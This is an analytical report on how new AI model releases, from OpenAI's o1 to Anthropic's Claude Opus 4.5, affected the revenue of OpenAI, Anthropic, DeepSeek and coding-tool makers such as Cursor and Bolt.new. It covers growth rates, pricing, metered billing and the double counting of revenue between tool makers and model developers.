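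Even a close fit could miss a large change in revenue. Suppose that o1-preview had raised OpenAI's growth from 3.2 to 4 times a year as soon as it was released. By the start of August 2025, revenue would have been a little over 20% above its old path, a gain of more than $2 billion a year. That gap is smaller than the 30% error that Epoch AI has allowed for a single revenue report. Combining several reports would make the gap easier to detect, but there are few from the months just before and after the release.

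A useful new capability can also help keep growth steady. A company that triples its revenue every year has to keep finding customers, and OpenAI's growth might have slowed in 2025 if it had still been selling only GPT-4o. Whether reasoning brought in those customers depends on what else was attracting them.

### The image-generation surge

The main rival explanation is the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Users began turning their photographs into cartoons in the style of Hayao Miyazaki, and demand from paying users was so heavy that OpenAI delayed the release to free users. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports that 100 million new users signed up in the first week. *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that a million joined within an hour on 31 March. ChatGPT's head of engineering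 told Orosz that the launch was orders of magnitude larger than anything the company had seen before, and by then OpenAI had already released o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini.

Little of this turned into revenue immediately. Movieguide (2025) relays a Business Insider report that ChatGPT's app downloads rose by 11% in the week of the launch, active users by 5% and subscription revenue by 6%. Growth of 3.2 times a year is already a little over 2% a week, so the launch immediately added perhaps 4% to app sales. Most of the new users were on the free plan, and any larger effect came as some of them started paying over the following months.

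Subscriber counts fit that pattern. ChatGPT's paying subscribers rose 29% in three months, from 15.5 million at the end of 2024 to 20 million around the start of April, according to The Information's *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%*. Nearly all of that rise came before the image tool could have had much effect. By July, three to four months later, the number had grown another 75% to about 35 million, according to a report relayed in ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025).

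At $20 a month, the 19.5 million subscribers added since December would pay $4.7 billion a year. That is about 70% of the increase in OpenAI's run rate from $5.5 billion to $12 billion, although higher-priced Pro accounts and any discounts make this approximate. Subscriptions therefore account for far more of OpenAI's growth in the first half of 2025 than API sales do.

The increase in subscribers after April came from both more users and a higher paying share. Around the start of that month, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, of whom 4% paid, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reaches new growth milestones and runs into capacity issues*. By July it had about 700 million, of whom 5% paid. At 4%, it would have had 28 million subscribers in July, so the larger audience accounts for roughly 8 million of the 15 million added and the higher share for the other 7 million. The image tool probably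 attracted much of the larger audience. The higher share could be partly due to o3, which arrived three weeks after the image tool, but it could equally come from people who joined to make pictures and wanted to make more.

OpenAI's computing capacity also grew in 2025, from 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts by Friar's figures, so the company could serve more customers regardless of what they wanted from ChatGPT.

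### Use of reasoning before and after GPT-5

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to select it. OpenAI changed this on 7 August with GPT-5, which answers easy questions quickly and spends longer on hard ones. It became the default for everyone, including free users. According to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, it would probably be the first reasoning model that tens of millions of people had used.

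Altman published figures on the change within days (quoted in Willison, 2025). The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Willison commented that very few people had been using the old menu to move up from GPT-4o.

Given the earlier figures, reasoning probably did not sell most of the new subscriptions. Nearly eleven months after o1-preview became available to Plus subscribers, 93% of them did not use a reasoning model on a typical day. Some may have subscribed to get help with a hard problem once a week, and Altman's figures exclude Pro subscribers, who had paid the most for heavy use. Still, if reasoning had been the main reason for paying, more subscribers would presumably have used it daily.

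Part of the delay in adoption came from having to choose a reasoning model from a menu. Plus subscribers' use of reasoning models more than tripled within days once they no longer had to do so. Altman's figures don't show how much those subscribers valued the change, because ChatGPT was now sending questions to a reasoning model automatically. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that the component that switched between modes was down for much of launch day, which may have made GPT-5 look less capable than it was.

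Developers responded at once, and Altman said that API traffic had roughly doubled in 24 hours. Newsio's *GPT-5's rollout fell flat for consumers* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said a week after the launch that GPT-5 was handling more than twice as much coding and agent-building work and over eight times as much reasoning. Friar said that Plus and Pro subscriptions were rising too, although some customers may have signed up to keep using older models (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI Can’t Get Enough Compute Even With $1B Revenue in July*).

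Total revenue, however, stayed close to its earlier path. A run rate of $13 billion at the start of August, growing 3.2-fold a year, would reach $21.1 billion at the end of December, and the reported figure was $21.4 billion. Some of that revenue came from ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan that OpenAI introduced in India in August and later extended to 170 more countries (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). Either the surge in API use after GPT-5 was too small a part of OpenAI's business to change the total, or it made up for slower growth elsewhere.

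### DeepSeek-R1, popular and nearly free

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model was close to the frontier, and its API price was less than a tenth of that of its nearest rival among reasoning models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app topped the App Store charts in Britain, the United States and China, and that shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion.

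DeepSeek earned little from this popularity. In early 2025 it calculated that its models would bring in $562,027 a day, or just over $200 million a year, if it charged R1's full price for all the text they processed. But it warned that actual revenue was "substantially lower", ThePrint reported, because the website and app were free and its other main model, V3, cost less. The Decoder adds that only the API earned money and that DeepSeek discounted it at night. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025 at about $7 million, or about 3% of the theoretical annual amount. DeepSeek had also published R1 as open source, so customers could use the model without paying DeepSeek.

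DeepSeek's revenue was larger in 2026. It took in about $70.7 million in the first seven months, according to The Information, and Sacra estimates that its run rate reached $1 billion in September. By then it was selling a newer flagship model, V4, and had raised its prices. The lag from R1 would be about a year and a half, but most of this revenue came from later models and higher prices. R1 itself earned little, despite its frontier capability, because DeepSeek gave most of it away.

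R1 mattered more for its effect on rivals' prices than for its own sales. The table gives API prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of a hypothetical response with 5,000 output tokens. The OpenAI figures come from *Reasoning in High Gear* and the R1 figures from The Decoder.

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of 5,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 30 cents |
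| o1-mini | $3.00 | $12.00 | 6 cents |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 2.2 cents |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 1.1 cents |

OpenAI priced o3-mini 93% below o1, which The Decoder called a likely response to DeepSeek. The timing supports this, but OpenAI had already previewed o3-mini in December, and a smaller model would have been cheaper to run anyway. o3-mini was also 63% cheaper than o1-mini, the model it replaced, but 93% is the better measure for customers who wanted o1's ability in mathematics or coding. To earn the same amount from them, OpenAI now had to sell almost fourteen times as much output. Competition can therefore reduce the revenue from a capability even as more people use it.

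R1 did not visibly slow ChatGPT's sales. Paying subscribers increased by 29% in the three months when R1, a model comparable to o1, became available for free. Habit and ChatGPT's other features may have kept people from switching, but this growth is another reason to doubt that most subscribers were paying for reasoning.

### Revenue by way of coding agents

One can argue that reasoning was commercially important but that its revenue came later, through coding agents, which plan, write, run and correct code over many steps. An agent has to detect a failed test, find the cause and try something else, and OpenAI trained o1 to work in a similar way. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were poorly suited to this work because they launched without function calling. o3-mini, released in January 2025, was OpenAI's first small reasoning model with function calling. It scored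 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, which was higher than any model OpenAI had released before.

Business use grew rapidly from this low base. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the average organisation used 320 times as many reasoning tokens through the API as a year earlier. If the price per token fell by 93% meanwhile, spending would have risen a little over twentyfold, but OpenAI did not publish the starting amount. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew tenfold in the months after August 2025, according to the company's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*.

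The reply is plausible, and the ChatGPT subscriber figures don't count against it, because this revenue would come mainly from programmers and companies. It is hard to test because coding agents also improved through training on programming tasks, better tools around the model and longer practice by their users. One possible explanation for the industry's growth in 2026, described by You and Bye, is that coding agents crossed a threshold with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If reasoning was essential to that, its main effect on revenue came more than a year after o1-preview, and much of the money went to Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

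## Coding tools, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Code

Makers of coding tools had been turning better models into revenue for well over a year before Claude Opus 4.5. Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, was earning about $4 million a year in April 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2025 it was earning more than $1 billion a year, and so was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Sales usually rose within a few months of the release of the model that made a tool useful, but the money went to companies that already had a suitable product or could build one quickly.

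### From the next line to the whole task

GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub released for general sale in 2022, began as a code completion tool. As a programmer types, it suggests how the line or function might continue, and the programmer can accept or ignore the suggestion. Completion needs a fast, cheap model more than a very capable one, because the suggestions are short and a bad one wastes little time.

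Editing across files is harder. The programmer describes a change in ordinary words, the tool gathers the relevant parts of the project, and the model rewrites several files so that they still work together. The model has to take in thousands of lines at once and return edits in a form the editor can apply. If it renames a function in one file but leaves the old name in another, the program breaks.

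A coding agent also has to run the code and correct it, so it needs a model that can operate other software and stay on course for many steps. Over that many steps, small gains in reliability matter a great deal. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so in 67%. Real agents can fix some of their own mistakes, partly thanks to reasoning training, so their success depends less sharply on per-step reliability than this arithmetic suggests.

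### Cursor's revenue and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Cursor used other models by default before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, co-founder Michael Truell says a few employees compared the models on the market. They tried the models on test problems and in their own work, and ran A/B tests that gave different users different models. The results surprised them. Truell calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet a "big jump" and says Cursor adopted it quickly.

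Anthropic published the interview to promote its models, and Truell gave no figures. But an A/B test changes only the model within the same product, a comparison outsiders don't have. It is good evidence that users did better with the new model, though it doesn't show how many more of them paid.

The table gives Cursor's annualized revenue and the average monthly growth since the previous figure, counting in whole months.

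| Date | Annualized revenue | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $4 million | |
| October 2024 | $48 million | 51% |
| January 2025 | $100 million | 28% |
| June 2025 | $500 million | 38% |
| November 2025 | over $1 billion | 15% |

The 2024 figures come from TechCrunch's reporting, as summarised in Best of AI's *In just 4 months AI coding assistant Cursor raised another $100M* (2024). McKay's *Anysphere Raises $105M for AI Coding Assistant Cursor, Reaching $2.5B Valuation* gives the company's figure for January, and SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats a report of the June figure. Cursor disclosed the last figure itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025).

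Cursor's revenue grew twelvefold in the six months around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. With figures for only the start and end of that period, we can't tell whether growth changed when Anthropic released the model. If revenue had grown by 51% every month since April, Cursor would already have been earning about $10 million a year at the release.

Cursor's revenue may also have been growing just as fast earlier in the year. Contrary Research reports that it grew a hundredfold (9,900%) in one year. That year can't be 2025, when revenue grew about tenfold, but it could be 2024 if Cursor began that year at about $1 million. Revenue would then have quadrupled between January and April, or grown by 59% a month, before the new model existed. On these figures, the release did not raise Cursor's growth rate. It may still have helped to keep the rate high while the company became twelve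 times larger. Fast growth is easier for a small company, since a tool earning $1 million a year can quadruple its revenue by signing up about 12,500 enthusiasts at $20 a month.

One such customer, a "diehard GPT4 user", wrote on Cursor's forum in *New Sonnet model is awesome and Cursor Composer works well with it* that they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a free trial of Cursor and bought a subscription the next morning. The lag was a day for this customer, who was already testing the product, but the post doesn't show how common such customers were.

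Cursor's growth sped up again in the first half of 2025, with most of the increase coming late in that period. Revenue passed $200 million in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI code editor startup Anysphere reportedly closes $900M funding round* (2025), and had reportedly reached $500 million by early June. Truell describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in late May, as further big improvements, especially at carrying out whole tasks. Sonnet 4 arrived too late to explain much of the rise, so any effect of new models on revenue in those months came mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its rivals. Cursor was also making substantial sales to large companies for the first time. It said in its November announcement that its enterprise revenue had grown a hundredfold since the start of the year.

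### One idea tried with two models

The history of Bolt.new separates the effect of the model from that of the product more clearly. Its maker, StackBlitz, had offered a browser-based programming environment since 2017. Programmers liked it, but few would pay for it, according to Growth Unhinged's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*. In early 2024, StackBlitz's chief executive, Eric Simons, built a prototype in which a model wrote applications from users' descriptions. Simons told Latent Space that StackBlitz had tried the best models available that January and February, but they weren't good enough at generating code.

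StackBlitz got access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, returned to the prototype on 1 July and launched Bolt.new in early October. Sacra's *Cursor for non-developers* puts annualized revenue at $4 million four weeks after the launch and $20 million eight weeks after it. Growth Unhinged reports $40 million after five months. Simons called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period", as quoted in Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz*. Earlier models needed a lot of extra software to find the right code and feed it to them, whereas the new one could often write a working application from a plain request.

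StackBlitz had the same team, idea and browser technology in February and July. The main change was the model, and a product that had seemed hopeless became a business. Founders tend to simplify such stories, and StackBlitz put three months of work into Bolt.new after getting the new model. A better prototype might have sold a little even with the older models. But it's hard to see how StackBlitz could have earned $20 million a year from a tool whose code usually failed.

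The first $4 million came about four and a half months after the model's release. StackBlitz spent three and a half of those months restarting and building the product, then reached $4 million four weeks after launching it.

Cursor's early history fits this account. Cursor reached $300 million two years after launch, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *The rise of Cursor*, so it launched around spring 2023. It therefore took about a year to reach $4 million with the models of that time. The comparison with Bolt.new is rough because Bolt.new also appealed to people who couldn't program, a much larger group than Cursor's customers.

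### Why the model alone was not enough

Any developer could buy Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the API, yet few coding tools grew like Cursor. Truell credits work on the product, and says in a profile by Product Growth that the founders feared spending time on anything else and avoided events, networking and, at first, hiring. Cursor's advantages included its own small models for quick predictions and software that automatically found the relevant parts of a project. SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024) describes both, along with the large models that Cursor bought from other companies.

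GitHub Copilot's growth is a reason not to credit Claude with all the new demand. Sacra estimates that Copilot was earning about $400 million a year in November 2024, up 281% in twelve months. That is an increase of almost $300 million, several times Cursor's revenue. GitHub only began to offer Claude in Copilot during 2024, so most of the increase must have come from OpenAI's models and Microsoft's existing relationships with companies. Spending on coding tools was already rising quickly, and Cursor would probably have benefited somewhat with any good model.

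Cursor and Claude Code offer a closer comparison, because both could run on Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. Cursor's revenue doubled between June and November, while Claude Code's grew to two and a half times its earlier level between early August and November. That is about 15% a month for Cursor and more than 30% for Claude Code. The shared model can't explain the difference. Claude Code started from a smaller base, which makes fast growth easier, and its design suited programmers who wanted to hand over a task rather than edit alongside the model. Anthropic also pays only the cost of running Claude, while Cursor pays Anthropic's price to use it.

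In August 2025 Cursor changed models again. According to Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, Cursor and JetBrains, another maker of programming software, replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 as their default. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, at 74.9% against 72.7%, and cost less than half as much on average. Neither Cursor's nor Anthropic's revenue trend visibly changed. Cursor's revenue kept growing, and Anthropic's total revenue rose from $5 billion in August to $7 billion in October. Users could still choose Claude, so the new default affected only those who hadn't picked a model. But this suggests that once several models were good enough, switching between them mattered much less to a tool's sales than the arrival of the first good one had.

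### Claude Code and Anthropic's growth in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made it generally available on 22 May with the Claude 4 models. The table shows Claude Code's run-rate revenue and Anthropic's total, which includes it.

| Date in 2025 | Claude Code ($ billion) | Anthropic, total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January | not yet released | about 1 |
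| Start of June | no figure | 3 |
| Start of July | no figure | 4 |
| August | 0.4, then over 0.5 | 5 |
| October | no figure | 7 |
| November | 1 | no figure |
| End of December | no figure | 9 |

The Information reported the rise from $3 billion to $4 billion in about a month, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* dates that report to 1 July. The January, August and October totals come from *Anthropic acquires Bun* (Willison, 2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* puts Claude Code's revenue at nearly $400 million in early August. Anthropic (2025) reported more than $500 million for the product at its funding round around the start of September, and later said that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in November, six months after its general release.

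The lag was short for Claude Code, which was earning at a pace of nearly $400 million a year within eleven weeks of its general release, or a little over five months after its preview. The model's effect on revenue can't be separated from the product's, because Anthropic launched both the preview and the general release together with new models.

Anthropic's run rate had tripled to $3 billion by the start of June, when Claude Code had been on general sale for little more than a week. Programmers were already paying to use the preview, but most of the growth must have come from elsewhere, most likely from other companies' coding tools. Asplund, in *Claude Code vs. Cursor*, estimates that the run rate was $1.4 billion in March and links its rise to API use by Cursor, Bolt.new and a similar tool called v0. If that estimate is right, the run rate grew by about 13% a month at the start of the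 year and by 35% or more a month in the spring. This faster growth would have come within about three months of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

By November Anthropic's total was probably about $8 billion, so Claude Code made up around an eighth of it. Willison had suspected that Claude Code accounted for a large part of Anthropic's growth. From the $1 billion figure, he inferred that much of the rest came from API customers, many of them makers of coding assistants, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown at the time. A Claude subscription also covers both chat and Claude Code, and Anthropic didn't explain in the $1 billion announcement how it divides the fee between them.

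The effect of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's revenue in 2024 is harder to find, because the release fell in the fifteen-month gap in Epoch AI's reports. The later accounts allow a rough check. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that recognised revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $380 million in 2024. Steady growth between the reports on either side of the gap would have produced about $400 million, while growth of 8% a month until the release and much faster growth afterwards would have produced about $325 million. The $380 million figure is closer to the steady-growth estimate, but an error in either report could be large enough to hide a change in growth after the release.

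### One payment in two companies' revenue

When a better model attracts more programmers to a coding tool, the tool maker's sales rise, and the new users' activity raises the model developer's API revenue in the same month, though not by the same amount. If a new model brings a tool 50% more subscribers on flat fees, and every subscriber uses twice as many tokens, the tool's revenue rises by 50% while its bill from the model developer triples. The Information wrote in July 2025 that Cursor's growth was directly adding to Anthropic's, and that Cursor was trying hard to rely less on Anthropic's models because Cursor's profit margins were probably thin.

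Adding Cursor's and Anthropic's revenue counts some of the money twice. Suppose a subscriber pays Cursor $20 a month, and Cursor pays Anthropic $15 for the tokens that subscriber uses. Cursor books $20 and Anthropic books $15, which makes $35 of revenue from $20 of spending. Subtracting the tool maker's payments to the model developer from the combined revenue gives the amount users spent.

For November 2025, the combined revenue figure for Cursor and Anthropic is at most $9 billion, with $1 billion from Cursor and $8 billion from Anthropic. Anthropic's figure already includes Claude Code's $1 billion, so adding it separately would count it twice. If Cursor paid all of its revenue to Anthropic, the combined figure would be $8 billion, because Anthropic's figure would already include Cursor's $1 billion too.

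The overlap may have been close to complete. VentureBeat's sources said that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion run rate in mid-2025. Anthropic's filing confirms that two customers made up nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, but doesn't name them. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) puts each at 12%, or about $550 million, and says investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

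Interpolating between Cursor's reported run rates also gives revenue of roughly $550 million for 2025. If Cursor was one of the two customers, it paid Anthropic about as much as it took in from its own users, before paying OpenAI or anyone else. The estimate could be off by a fifth, and the guess about the customers' names could be wrong. But Sacra reports that Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was only slightly positive by April 2026. Cursor raised more than $3 billion from investors in 2025, so it could afford to sell at or below cost. If it did, some of Anthropic's revenue growth came from investors' money rather than from what programmers were willing to pay.

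In autumn 2025, Cursor released its own coding model with version 2.0 of its editor, The Decoder reported. When Cursor moves a task from Anthropic's models to its own, it pays Anthropic less, but programmers don't spend less on Cursor. Anthropic's API revenue from coding tools could therefore fall even while demand for AI coding keeps growing.

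## Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's revenue in early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. The company's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Growth had clearly sped up by the middle of January, and the run rate was $47 billion by May 2026. This is the strongest evidence since ChatGPT that revenue can respond quickly to a better model. But Anthropic also launched new products, changed how it billed companies and raised prices around the same time, and each of these could explain part of the rise.

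### What changed in long coding tasks

Opus is Anthropic's line of large, expensive models, and Sonnet is its mid-sized line. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass 80%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI*, but a gain of three or four points doesn't look like a turning point.

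Early users described a larger change in long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes customers who reported steady performance through unsupervised 30-minute coding sessions, and a restructuring job that spanned two codebases and used three coordinated agents. One customer reported 50% to 75% fewer errors when the model operated other software or built programs. Anthropic's own testers said that tasks that had been nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach.

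A modest gain in reliability can have this effect because errors accumulate over a long task. Once a model is reliable enough, handing over a whole task takes less effort than doing it oneself, and people start delegating.

Anthropic chose these comments to promote the model, and independent reactions on release were less enthusiastic. Kanchwala reports that ZDNet's reviewer found Opus 4.5 passed only half of a set of coding tests. OpenAI and Google had both released strong models within the previous week, and *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) presented the release of Opus 4.5 as an attempt to win back the lead in coding.

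Willison's view was much stronger six months later. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) argues that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each combined with its maker's coding agent, were the first models good enough to get useful work done reliably. In a talk that May, quoted in *Link* (sahilds1, 2026), Willison said this had taken a little while to become clear. If a close observer needed time to notice the change, many paying customers probably needed weeks.

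### Anthropic's run rate from month to month

The growth between two reported run rates can be converted to a monthly rate:

monthly growth = (later figure ÷ earlier figure)^(30.4 ÷ days between them) − 1

| Date | Run rate ($ billion) | Growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | |
| End of December 2025 | 9 | 10% |
| 12 February 2026 | 14 | 37% |
| Around 1 March 2026 | 19 | 73% |
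| 6 April 2026 | 30 | 47% |
| May 2026 | 47 | 42% |

Anthropic (2026) gave the February figure when it announced a funding round, and the company gave the April figure when it announced a deal for computing capacity. The Technology Express' *Anthropic Surpasses $30 Billion Annualized Revenue as AI Growth Accelerates* gives the $19 billion figure and dates it to late February. Willison quotes the May figure from another funding announcement. The calculation dates the October and May figures to the middle of each month.

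Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year (21% a month), or perhaps sevenfold a year (18% a month) since July 2025. Revenue grew much faster than that in every interval of 2026. Growth averaged 45% a month between the end of December and the middle of May, a rate that would multiply revenue almost 90 times in a year.

The rates for single intervals are less certain. If the $19 billion figure is for 5 March, growth up to then was 56% a month rather than 73%. If Anthropic did not reach $47 billion until the last week of May, growth since April was about 31% a month. Even these lower rates are well above the earlier trend.

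Recognised revenue also accelerated. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Sacra gives $4.585 billion for all of 2025 and $2.545 billion for its first nine months, which leaves about $2.0 billion for the fourth quarter. Nolan gives $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Revenue therefore grew by about 46% in the last quarter of 2025, 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second. For comparison, revenue that grows 7- to 10-fold a year grows by 63% to 78% a quarter.

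These accounts also support the disputed run rates. Willison notes that the writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure when Anthropic announced it. Each run rate mostly reflects sales over the previous four weeks, so it describes the level of sales about two weeks before its date. A smooth path through the figures, shifted back by two weeks, implies first-quarter revenue of a little under $4.9 billion, within 3% of the amount Anthropic booked.

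### Six to eight weeks

Opus 4.5 had no visible effect on Anthropic's total revenue in 2025. Growth in the fourth quarter was below the earlier trend, even though the model was on sale for the last five weeks.

Growth in Anthropic's run rate appears to have sped up in mid to late January 2026. This estimate assumes an abrupt switch to growth of 55% a month, the average pace between 12 February and 6 April. If the run rate had been growing sevenfold a year until the switch, the switch would have had to come around 20 January for the run rate to reach $14 billion on 12 February. If it had been growing at the slower pace of late 2025, the date would be 16 January. Rounding in the $9 billion figure could move either date by about a week. Because the run rate is based on the previous 28 days, customers' spending must have sped up about two weeks earlier, in the first days of January. Spending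 therefore sped up about six weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the run rate about eight weeks after it.

Part of January's rise could have been a rebound from a low December figure, since many companies use less software in the last week of the year. But such a rebound would have ended within weeks, and the run rate more than doubled again between 12 February and 6 April.

Figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, point to the same date. Its run rate reached $1 billion in November. On 12 February, Anthropic said the run rate was more than $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it was at most about $1.3 billion on 1 January. It therefore grew by up to about 30% in the last weeks of 2025, then more than doubled in the next six weeks. Weekly users also doubled over those six weeks. Anthropic cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was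 writing 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, double the share a month earlier.

Claude Code directly accounted for about a quarter of the $5 billion increase in Anthropic's run rate in those weeks. The rest came from other companies' products built on Claude, chat subscriptions and other business use. Some of that revenue also came from coding, since makers of coding tools were among Anthropic's largest API customers, but Anthropic did not say how much.

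### Epoch AI's threshold explanation

You and Bye suggest that the surge came from coding agents reaching a critical threshold around the time of Opus 4.5. They compare it with OpenAI's surge after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which slowed in 2024. On this view, a capability earns little until it is good enough for a common task. Many customers then adopt it at once, and growth slows when most of those who want it have it.

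The explanation fits the small benchmark gain, because customers respond to whether the agent can finish their work, and a few benchmark points can make that difference. It also fits the sudden break in the revenue trend. You and Bye offer it as one possible reading and leave open how long the growth would last, which depends on whether agents cross further thresholds, such as managing large projects or automating office work outside programming. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, as this explanation and several others would predict.

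Price complicates the comparison with ChatGPT. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5, a third of the price of earlier Opus models. One customer quoted in the launch announcement said that Opus had always been the best but too expensive. The new model also used fewer tokens: at a medium setting, it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Both changes reduce revenue per task, so customers must have given the model far more work for revenue to rise as it did. Some may have done so because of the lower price and others because of the model's ability, and the revenue figures don't show how many were in each group.

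### Claude Cowork and Opus 4.6

Of the new products, Claude Cowork best fits the timing of the faster revenue growth. Anthropic launched it in January 2026, the month growth sped up. Cowork brings Claude Code's abilities to people who don't write software, with add-ons for jobs such as sales, law and finance. Anthropic's February announcement gave no revenue for Cowork, so its share of the rise is unknown.

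Cowork probably did not start the surge by itself. Use of Claude Code, on general sale since May 2025, doubled in the same weeks. Cowork also depended on a model that could carry out long tasks, so its revenue came partly from the same improvement. As with Bolt.new in 2024, a better model made a new product worth selling, but this time Anthropic already had a popular agent to adapt and launched Cowork within about two months of the model's release.

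Opus 4.6, the next version, came out about a week before the $14 billion announcement. According to Dubach, it could take in a million tokens at once and let several agents work as a team in Claude Code, for the same price as Opus 4.5. On its earlier trend, Anthropic would have had a run rate of about $11.5 billion on 12 February. Only a quarter of the 28-day window fell after the release of Opus 4.6, so the new model would have had to almost double Anthropic's sales immediately to explain the additional $2.5 billion.

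Opus 4.6 may well have added to the growth that followed. The fastest growth in the table was in the interval that began a week after its release, although that rate is also the least certain. From February, the figures reflect the combined effect of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Cowork.

### Metered billing

The change in how Anthropic charged large companies is a more serious alternative explanation. In August 2025, Anthropic charged Enterprise customers a fee for each employee's account, which included enough use for a typical working day. It later cut the fee to $20 a month per account and charged for all use at API prices. Willison could not find the exact date, but The Information quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said the change happened in November 2025, the month Opus 4.5 was released.

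Such a change can greatly raise revenue without any new demand. Willison paid $100 for an individual plan and estimated that his use of Claude Code over 30 days would have cost $1,200 at API prices. A company paying the new Enterprise rates would owe $1,220 for an employee who worked the same way. Few companies' bills would have risen twelvefold, because many employees use much less and managers can set limits.

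However, existing customers moved to the new terms only when they renewed their contracts, which typically last a year. If renewals were spread evenly, about a sixth of these customers would have switched by the middle of January. That would produce a gradual rise over twelve months rather than a sharp break in the seventh or eighth week. New customers paid the metered rates from the start, but revenue from them also depended on demand for the product.

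Claude Code's figures also suggest that billing played a small part at first. Between 1 January and 12 February, its weekly users doubled and its revenue slightly more than doubled, so revenue per user hardly changed. If companies had mainly been paying more for the same use, revenue would have grown much faster than user numbers. However, an influx of light users could have hidden higher bills for heavy ones.

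Metering probably affected the size of the surge more than its date. Sacra reports that usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Because most customers paid this way, Anthropic earned more as soon as they gave its agents more work. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. Greater use, higher prices and the new billing terms all contributed to that increase.

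### The price rises of April 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both raised the price of their best models in April. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April at the same price per token as before, but the model divided the same text into more tokens, and Willison put the effective increase at about 40%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April at twice the API price of GPT-5.4. It also began charging for Codex, its coding agent, by the token instead of by the message. The new rates applied to most plans from 2 April and to existing company contracts from 23 April.

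These changes came too late to explain the first part of the surge, because Anthropic's run rate had already passed $30 billion by 6 April, more than three times its level at the end of December. But higher prices could explain a good part of the next $17 billion. If usage fees made up 79% of the $30 billion, and every customer had moved to Opus 4.7 at once and kept their usage the same, the run rate would have risen by about $9.5 billion. The true effect must have been smaller, because many customers used cheaper models or switched later, and some would have cut back.

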